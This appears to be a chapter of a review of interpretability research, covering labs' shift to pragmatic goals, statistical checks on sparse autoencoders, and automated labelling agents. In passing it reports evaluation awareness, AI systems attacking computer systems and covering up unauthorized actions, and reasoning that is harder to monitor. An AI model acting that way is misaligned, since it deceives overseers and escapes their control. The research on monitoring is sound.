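By the time Goodfire published its results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete explanation as its main aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues said that progress in ambitious reverse engineering, both their own and others', had disappointed them. They had also found that sparse autoencoders often failed to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough to show safety-relevant behaviours that researchers could now study directly.

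They thought it was too easy to do interpretability research that felt like progress but led nowhere. Their remedy is to choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a "proxy task", a smaller problem on which success can be measured. Examples include discovering a goal that another team has hidden in a model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning, and try more complicated ones only if those fail.

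In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They could investigate this by finding and suppressing the relevant patterns in its activations, without explaining the rest of the model.

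Nanda, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind still recommend basic research driven by curiosity, as long as projects begin in a setting likely to teach something useful, have a time limit, and end with a proxy task that tests whether the insight is real. These conditions make it harder for researchers to mislead themselves, but a project that needs ten years of groundwork before it helps with any practical task would be unlikely to meet them. A complete explanation of a large model might be such a project.

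Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. It had long aimed to reverse engineer models completely, but in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in production monitors.

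Lindsey's other reasons concern urgency. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and developers needed to find out why. Anthropic had also found written reasoning less informative, and OpenAI similarly reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. These reasons would apply even if complete explanation were possible, because developers can't investigate this month's incident with a method that takes ten years to develop.

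Anthropic's team is keeping some longer-term work, mainly basic research on how models think and how training generalises to situations it did not include. Lindsey notes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Explaining why may not require an account of every neuron. The team now studies models at several levels of abstraction, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

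## How can a true explanation be told from a plausible false one?

One way to find out whether a method produces false explanations is to use it where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan using a method common at the time. Some spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the neuroscientists had checked a great many spots without allowing for chance matches.

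*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false results, and that better statistics would remove only some of them. It mainly proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, which has a margin of error and must outperform stated alternatives.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so any account of how it learned to recognise praise is false. To show how easily such accounts arise, researchers gave random weights to BERT, a 2018 language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

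The correlations were weak, and a standard correction for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers scramble their input without destroying the information in it. "Wonderful" and "terrible" enter the network as different lists of numbers and usually leave as different lists, so a probe can learn to tell them apart using information that was already in the input rather than anything the network computed.

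A fairer test compares the trained model with random versions of itself. Researchers train the same probe on the real model and on *B* random versions, then calculate:

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well as the real model. If 3 out of 100 random versions match the real model, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random versions can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the real model.

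With 100 random versions, several familiar results became weaker:

| What the probe predicted | Trained model against a simple guess | Trained model against random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer much better | No layer clearly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Location of named places (Pythia 160M) | Much better, even before the first layer | Better by the final layers |

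The random versions of Pythia kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input. From these lists alone, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. The later layers added to this, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and versions of the same models with random weights. As another control, they gave the trained models a new random list of numbers every time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable meaning. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge where each feature was active. A score of 0.5 on this test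 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to 0.5. Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, gives scores of 0.79 for the trained version and 0.87 to 0.88 for the random ones. If these second-hand figures are right, the random versions looked more interpretable than the trained one.

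This happened because features in random networks tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", which is very easy to label. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −(*p₁* log₂ *p₁* + *p₂* log₂ *p₂* + …)

Here each *p* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on one token. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features in the trained models covered many tokens and still had accurate labels, as we would expect of an abstract concept. The average label score did not show this difference.

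### Structure that comes from the text

Sparse autoencoders can produce these results while working correctly, because text already has the structure they look for. Most words and topics are absent most of the time. Suppose a token's embedding is a sum of a few feature directions, written *Dz*, where *D* holds the directions and *z* the strengths. Multiplying it by a random grid of weights *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, the same features at the same strengths with new directions. A "papers" feature found in a random network can therefore be real even though the network did not learn it.

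Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and say that their criticism is of the average scores. Other evidence also points to a difference between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models. In models that play chess, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts such as a fork, unlike words, are not rare patterns in the input.

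How much a comparison with a random network matters depends on the claim. An alarm for requests about explosives can work well with information that was already in the user's words. A claim that the model has formed a plan, or has learned to recognise tests, is about something that came from training, so it needs the comparison.

### A hundred discoveries from nothing

The salmon's problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 features and wants to know which are more active when a model lies. The researcher compares honest and dishonest answers, calculates a *p* value for each feature, and counts anything below 0.001 as a hit. If no feature has anything to do with lying, the expected number of hits is:

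100,000 × 0.001 = 100

A few of these will probably have suggestive labels, such as "excuses" or "secrets", and an article that shows only those will look convincing.

Now suppose that 20 features really do track lying, and that the test detects each of them 90% of the time. The researcher gets about 18 true hits and 100 false ones, so 85% of the discoveries are wrong. Testing the 118 hits again on a held-out sample, meaning answers set aside at the start, solves most of the problem:

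| Step | Expected true hits | Expected false hits |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 100,000 features | 18 | 100 |
| Retest the hits on held-out answers | 16 | 0.1 |

If there is too little data to set some aside, the researcher can use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false hit by the number of tests. For a 5% chance and 100,000 tests, the threshold is 0.05/100,000, or 0.0000005. This lets few false hits through but also misses true features with weak effects. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of hits that are false, which is often enough when the hits are only candidates for further study.

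Both solutions work only if researchers apply them strictly. A correction has to count every test, including abandoned ones, and a sample is no longer held out once someone has used it to choose between features. Neither solution corrects a flaw that runs through all the data. If the dishonest answers are all shorter than the honest ones, a feature that detects short answers will pass every test even though it has nothing to do with lying.

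Large dictionaries may have inflated published scores in a similar way, because some of their many features will line up with almost any concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and, in some of the autoencoders, fixed the features' directions at random. They then used a common benchmark, which picks the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. In one comparison, the autoencoder with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one.

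### When several explanations fit

A larger sample does not help researchers choose between two explanations that predict exactly the same data. The XOR function, for example, gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same answer for every input, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

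Looking inside a network may not be enough to identify the true explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own, with an average of 536 consistent readings of the neurons as logic gates per circuit.

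The researchers then repeated the experiment on other small networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce it further. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

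These counts overstate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one connection count as rivals. Logic functions on two inputs also rule out few explanations, whereas a language model's behaviour on varied text should rule out more. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

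*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how competing explanations arise and how an experiment can separate them. Neurons A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing B leaves every answer correct, which suggests that only A matters, but removing A gives the same result, which suggests that only B matters. If a researcher instead sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both neurons.

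Real models have such duplicates too, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose them all.

This is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* wants researchers to state three things: which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allowed, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation *e* is then:

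error(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

*D* is the chosen measure of how far apart two answers are. If the only question is what the two-neuron network outputs for each input, then A alone, B alone, and both together are all explanations with zero error. Only one of them still has zero error when questions about interventions are added. Researchers should report all the explanations that tie, and say how much an estimate varies between samples or runs.

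This doesn't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their own explanation, but it lets readers see which questions they chose. It is less useful when a researcher is exploring a model for ideas and has nothing to test yet.

### Training the same dictionary twice

An autoencoder's training also starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. If its features are the concepts the model uses, a different seed should produce the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds when autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. The same problem appeared in three language models and several types of autoencoder, though the older type that penalises total strength was more stable than the newer one that keeps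 a fixed number of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's own concepts.

The 30% figure makes the results look less reproducible than they are. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually, and most responded to rare details of wording or spelling.

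Together, even the unstable features often covered the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Suppose one run produces the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another produces (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs cover the same plane, but no feature in the first run closely matches one in the second. A statement about the whole plane would hold in both runs, even though a label for any one of the four directions describes an arbitrary choice.

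Researchers could therefore train several dictionaries and rely only on the features that recur. For a model with 70 billion weights, each extra set of dictionaries with a million features per layer would cost about $350,000. Ignoring the features that don't recur would usually reduce accuracy only slightly, but researchers might then miss the trigger of a backdoor, which could look like a feature for a rare detail of wording.

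Seeds also affect the scores used to compare autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that most scores on SAEBench, the standard set of tests, changed more than the field had assumed when the same autoencoder was measured again with a new seed. A slightly higher score for a new design may therefore not show that the design is better. Chanin also recommends dropping two of the measures.

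### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

Suppose that a feature for lying has survived the held-out test. Researchers can put it through five kinds of check, which are listed here roughly in order of strength:

| Check | What a pass suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random network | Training produced the pattern | The pattern may be learned but have nothing to do with lying |
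| Predict new inputs | The pattern is not an accident of one sample | New inputs may share the old flaw, and the model may not use the pattern |
| Intervene on the feature | The feature can affect behaviour | Backups can hide a real cause, and a forced change can create a false one |
| Compare independent methods | The result does not depend on one tool | Methods that share data or assumptions can share mistakes |
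| Plant a known answer | The method can find this kind of mechanism | Natural mechanisms may be harder to find |

The order is only rough, since one careful intervention is worth more than agreement between two weak methods.

Random baselines are informative only if they are really random. Korznikov and colleagues also built autoencoders whose directions could move by up to 37 degrees from a random starting point. These almost matched fully trained ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and did just as well on an intervention test (0.73 against 0.72). In that test, researchers change an activation so that the model's answer for the country Paris is in becomes Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French.

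A limit of 37 degrees still leaves a lot of room for learning, so this result is less damning than it sounds. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, on a scale where identical directions score 1. A direction that can move by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any concept. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the intervention score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Intervention therefore does separate trained features from random ones, but random directions still score about 0.6, so a successful edit is weaker evidence than it appears.

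Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Turning up a feature may push the activation into a state that the model never reaches by itself and switch on a pathway that normally does nothing. The model might then start lying, even though the feature plays no part when it lies without the intervention. It helps to also test whether suppressing the feature stops the model from lying in cases where it already does.

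Agreement between methods is most convincing when the methods would fail in different ways. Two autoencoders trained on the same text could both find a feature for the word "lie", so their agreement would be weak evidence about lying. A probe trained on different examples would add stronger evidence, and so would an activation verbalizer whose output mentioned deception when the prompt had not, although verbalizers confabulate.

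Researchers can count what a method has missed only if they planted the answer themselves. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four current designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

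It is unclear how well this result carries over to language models. The artificial task was harder in one way, because the activations had only 100 numbers, or five for every active feature, compared with about 14 for the researchers' typical Gemma 2 2B autoencoder. But the planted features occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery even harder. The experiment does show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features.

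### The checks applied to one small model

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) combines several of these checks into a five-stage procedure and tries it on GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. All the experiments took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

| Stage | What Munigety did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Wrote down hypotheses and what would count for or against them | Three possible outcomes for removing a feature: large, partial or no effect |
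| Extraction | Trained an autoencoder and looked for features that prefer one name | Found features with very large differences between names |
| Causal test | Swapped attention heads' outputs between prompts and removed features | One head restored the whole preference for the right name, but features had only partial effects |
| Robustness | Changed the words, the names and the form of the sentence | The head still worked, but the features' effects weakened |
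| Deployment | Used the features as alarms, with assumed costs for errors | Very large estimated savings |

The causal test changed the conclusion most. The features for names looked like the mechanism that chooses the answer when judged by their activity alone. Removing one lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7 logits. The model preferred the right name by 3.73 logits on average, so a drop of that size would take the right name from about 42 times as likely as the wrong one to about 21 times. Even with 15 such features removed at once, the model was right on 98% of the prompts, so the features contribute to the answer but are not essential to it.

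The more exclusively a feature responded to one name, the less removing it tended to matter, with a correlation of −0.56. Ranking features by how cleanly they respond, a natural way to choose examples for an article, would therefore have selected some of the least influential.

In the robustness stage, the features were still active in the right places under some changes, but removing the features had much less effect than before. A test on new inputs alone would have missed this. An explanation can therefore still predict when a feature will be active when it is no longer right about what the feature does. The attention head, by contrast, still restored 96% of the preference when Munigety rephrased the sentences.

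The deployment figures deserve less weight. Munigety assumed that 2% of answers are wrong and that each missed error costs $50, so 1,000 answers would cost $1,000 without an alarm. The best alarm cut this to $8.96, which is possible only if it misses fewer than one error in a hundred. Such a low miss rate is plausible for one sentence pattern with 16 names, but very unlikely for a model that talks to the public.

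The procedure also has gaps. Its five stages do not require a comparison with a random network, so the autoencoder's features could partly reflect the names in the prompt rather than anything GPT-2 learned to do with them. Munigety used the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 as the known answer for checking the attention heads. But nobody had deliberately built that circuit into the model, and its discoverers showed that it was incomplete.

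## How reliable are AI systems that label and investigate the parts of another model?

A language model can label a feature for a fraction of a cent, so a developer can afford to label every feature in a large dictionary. The labels are informative on average, but the scores for individual labels are too noisy to show which ones to trust. Agents that run their own experiments can correct some bad labels, but published comparisons don't yet show that these agents do better overall than a model that sees the evidence once and answers.

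### Writing a label and testing it

Automated labelling starts by running the model on a large body of text and recording where each feature or neuron is active. A program selects some of these texts, marks the active tokens and gives them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short label. A second model, the scorer, reads the label and predicts where the feature is active in texts the explainer did not see. The label's score measures how well those predictions match the recorded activations.

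The choice of texts matters a great deal. Take an invented feature that is active whenever something is late. Its ten strongest activations all come from complaints about flights, so the explainer writes "delayed flights". Among 100 active texts of all strengths, however, only 28 mention flights. The others concern late trains, overdue library books and postponed meetings. Suppose the scorer accepts those 28 texts and correctly rejects 98 of 100 inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

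| Active texts used in the test | Active texts accepted | Inactive texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| All 100 | 28% | 98% | 63% |

The label looks almost perfect if the test uses only the kind of text that produced it.

### From neurons to millions of features

OpenAI made this procedure well known in May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 and then simulate each neuron from its label by predicting a strength for every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*, where *ā* and *s̄* are their averages:

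*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the simulation is 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 56/√(51.2 × 80) = 0.875, although the label missed one of the two active tokens.

OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. About 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. GPT-4's labels were better than those of smaller models but worse than people's. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its labels, saw how the neurons responded to those counterexamples, and revised the labels.

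Even the high scores overstated how reliable the labels were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a neuron was active on all the texts its label covered and on no others, and whether the model used the neuron for tasks involving the concept. GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the behaviour the labels implied.

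Simulation is also expensive, because the scorer has to give a number for every token. In July 2024 the nonprofit research group EleutherAI proposed cheaper tests. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that should activate the feature. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

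Those totals cover very little testing. At EleutherAI's prices for Claude, one label and one batch of five test passages per feature would cost about $8,900. The group's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), put detection on 100 passages at $588 per 100,000 features with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. At that rate, scoring alone would cost about $8,800 for 1.5 million features.

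Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Labels based only on the strongest activations were precise but missed many weaker ones, as in the flight example. Labels based on passages sampled across the whole range scored better but were sometimes too vague. Using a larger model than Llama made little difference, and the labels were about as good as those a person wrote. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

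Some features have no good label of this kind, however capable the explainer is. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. An explainer that uses a feature's effect on the output can label it easily, but a standard pipeline would classify it as uninterpretable. Rare features are also hard to label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in 10 million tokens of text, so the explainer had no examples from which to produce a label.

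### How much a score says about a label

A useful score should stay roughly the same when someone repeats the test with new passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this on about 250 features at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

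A value above 0.75 counts as good and one below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no detectable consistency. For dictionary features from Apertus-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the results were:

| What changed between tests | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text (web pages, Wikipedia, code) | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random sample from the same source | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
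| Model that wrote the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

A feature may behave differently in code and in Wikipedia articles, so some of the instability in the first row could reflect real differences. That explanation doesn't apply to the second row, which compares random samples. With simulation and detection, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two lists of ten picked at random from 250 features, which would share 0.4 features on average.

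Averages were much steadier. On the smaller model in the study, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four sources of text. A researcher can therefore estimate roughly how good a set of labels is without knowing which labels are good. Comparing two dictionaries is riskier, because the choices in the table affected scores more than the dictionary's design did.

If repeated samples are independent, averaging about 40 of them would raise the reliability of detection from 0.07 to 0.75, according to a standard formula. Scoring would then cost about 40 times as much, which would cancel most of the savings since 2023.

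A stable score can still be misleading if the test reveals the correct answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. In passages where the feature was active, the software marked only the tokens with fairly strong activations. In the other passages, it marked random tokens, as many as the average number with any activation at all. The inactive passages therefore had more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the active ones.

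A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number of marks in the inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9% without using the labels, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read them. OpenAI's 2023 data has a similar flaw, because the files list the five most strongly activating passages first. Across 400 neurons, a rule based on that order had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, while GPT-4's simulations had 0.160.

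The language models don't seem to have used the number of marks as a clue. When Chen removed it, the one model he retested got the same average score, and he did not find that published rankings were wrong. Still, the result means that a score of 84% by itself proves little about a label.

Chen also built a fairer test from ordinary stretches of text and gave it to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 on average when it read the right labels, and at 0.013 when it read labels from other features. This is good evidence that the labels contain real information, but they are still far from describing the features fully. Chen recommends publishing every score beside the best score a rule can get without the label.

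### Agents that test their own labels

An explainer that is given only one batch of passages can't test its first label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that tests and revises its labels. For each proposed label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model and records the results. It then ranks the competing labels on seven measures, checks where the best ones failed and revises them. If two quite different labels do equally well, it reports that the feature may have more than one meaning.

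The original label for one Gemma 2 feature was about knowledge and understanding of technology. After a few rounds, the system found that the feature responds to informal French. The first explainer had based its label on the topic of the passages and missed their language.

The overall results look impressive at first. For each feature, the system compared the original label with up to four refined ones:

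| Model used | Features | Original label ranked first | A refined label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

But each original label competes against four refined ones, so if all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini's result almost exactly matches that rate, and Claude's exceeds it by only two features out of 60. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first nearly twice as often as chance would predict, so a typical revision was probably worse than the label it replaced.

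The ranking may be too unreliable to make keeping the best of five labels worthwhile. Four of its seven measures depend on a language model's judgement, and the detection test used only five active and five inactive texts. In the French example, one refined label ranked above the original even though the texts that should have activated the feature, according to the label, activated it less than the control texts did. Higher scores on other measures, including the detection test and a language model's rating of the label, offset this result.

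The system's second loop finds features worth explaining. A user supplies groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages, and the system looks for features that are much more active in one group than in the others. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit false discoveries, then has a language model screen the candidates. For Arabic and Hebrew, this left 6 features out of 3,394.

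Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also applied the search to neurons in one of OpenAI's weight-sparse models. OpenAI researchers had spent about a day finding four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. The search found two of them in under two minutes. This step is a statistical comparison, so the result could not have come from a model's memory of the published paper. The 16 groups of Python code it compared did help, because they included strings in single and in double quotation marks.

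Refining a label took 13 calls to a language model and about 17,000 tokens. With GPT-4o mini, the measured cost was 0.6 cents per feature, 34 times as much as a single attempt. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project 12 cents per feature for the more capable GPT-5.4, but their projection for GPT-4o mini is only a third of what they measured. GPT-5.4 costs about 67 times as much per token, so the same number of tokens would cost about 41 cents. The last column below is for a 70-billion-weight model with a million features at each of its 80 layers:

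| Work per feature | Cost per feature | 1.5 million features | 80 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $300 | $16,000 |
| Detection test on 100 passages, Llama 70B | $0.006 | $8,800 | $470,000 |
| Refinement by an agent, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $9,200 | $490,000 |
| Refinement by an agent, GPT-5.4 | $0.41 | $610,000 | $33 million |

Training the dictionaries would cost about $350,000, by the earlier estimate. Labelling them once adds little. Testing the labels properly can cost more than training the dictionaries, so agents make most sense for the few hundred features that someone intends to rely on.

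### Agents that explain circuits

Explaining a circuit is harder than labelling a feature, because the agent has to work out what each part contributes to a task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that receives 20 prompts and a list of the parts in a known circuit. It studies one part at a time, in rounds. In each round it reads its latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments. It can look up which tokens an attention head attends to, see which words the head's output makes more likely, and swap activations between prompts. Another call to Claude then groups the parts by function.

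The researchers tested the agent on six circuits that people had already explained. Two perform the Mary and John task, in different models. The other four choose a later year, complete an acronym, name the colour of an object and track which object is in which box. GPT-5 judged which human explanation, if any, matched each of the agent's descriptions. Over three runs, the agent used its tools 6,382 times, or about 14 times per part.

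The system's explanations often agreed with the human ones, though seldom completely. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, did about as well.

The researchers then examined the disagreements and found that some of the human answers were doubtful. One published study had described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. In the task with boxes, several heads in a group of 40 that was supposed to fetch the right object did not do so consistently. An agent that described these heads accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the human answers.

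Agreement was no more reliable as evidence, because the agent might already have known the answer. When the researchers asked, both Claude and GPT-5 could describe the Mary and John circuit from memory. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the tests, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so the researchers could easily have missed the problem if they hadn't asked.

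Claude did not recognise the study of the boxes, but it could guess roughly how the circuit worked because there are only a few sensible ways to do such a simple task. A good guess might be right for a familiar circuit but wrong for the unusual mechanism that an investigator most needs to understand.

To see whether the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed the agent's results with scrambled ones:

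result shown = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × scrambled result

Accuracy on the Mary and John task barely fell until the noise level *α* passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. So the agent used its evidence and didn't rely on memory alone. At lower noise levels, the test can't distinguish memory from an ability to read a faint signal.

Comparing final answers also does not measure the quality of the research. For instance, the agent tried sentences about companies instead of people to see whether a head for names would still work. The one-shot system could not do this, but the two received similar scores.

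### A test that needs no human answer

The same researchers propose a way to check an agent's groups without asking an expert. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies, and measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions. They define the distance between the heads as the average of the two changes.

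A good grouping puts each head close to its own group and far from the others. If *a* is a head's average distance from the rest of its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is:

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, for example, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head seems to belong elsewhere. The researchers ran the test on five of the six circuits:

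| Task and model | Heads | Human groups | Agent (average) | One-shot system (average) | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 18 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | 14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 8 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Object colours, GPT-2 medium | 27 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | 64 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

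Both systems beat random grouping in every case, and neither was clearly better. They came close to the human groups on some small circuits but fell well short on the largest. For four of the five tasks, groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the human ones, so the test seems to measure something real.

Even the human groups scored only 0.21 at best. Either the measure is noisy or many heads don't fall into neat groups. More importantly, the test doesn't check the descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads, give a completely false explanation of the group and still get full marks. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept. Agents that search for a flaw someone has planted in a model are easier to grade, because the answer is known and isn't in any published paper.

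All these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. More capable models may design better experiments, but their training data is also likely to include more of the papers used to test them.

### When the writer and the grader make the same mistakes

Using one model to check another works best if they have different weaknesses. Suppose an explainer and a scorer each overlook an important exception for 20% of features. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it for 4% of features. If they always miss the same exceptions, both will miss it for 20%, and the scorer will catch none of the explainer's oversights.

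Many projects use the same model to write labels and to test them. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), GPT-4o mini writes each label and then uses it to predict which passages activate the feature. *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes an agent for labelling features, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to both write and judge the explanations, but warns that the results may inherit the model's biases and recommends human review.

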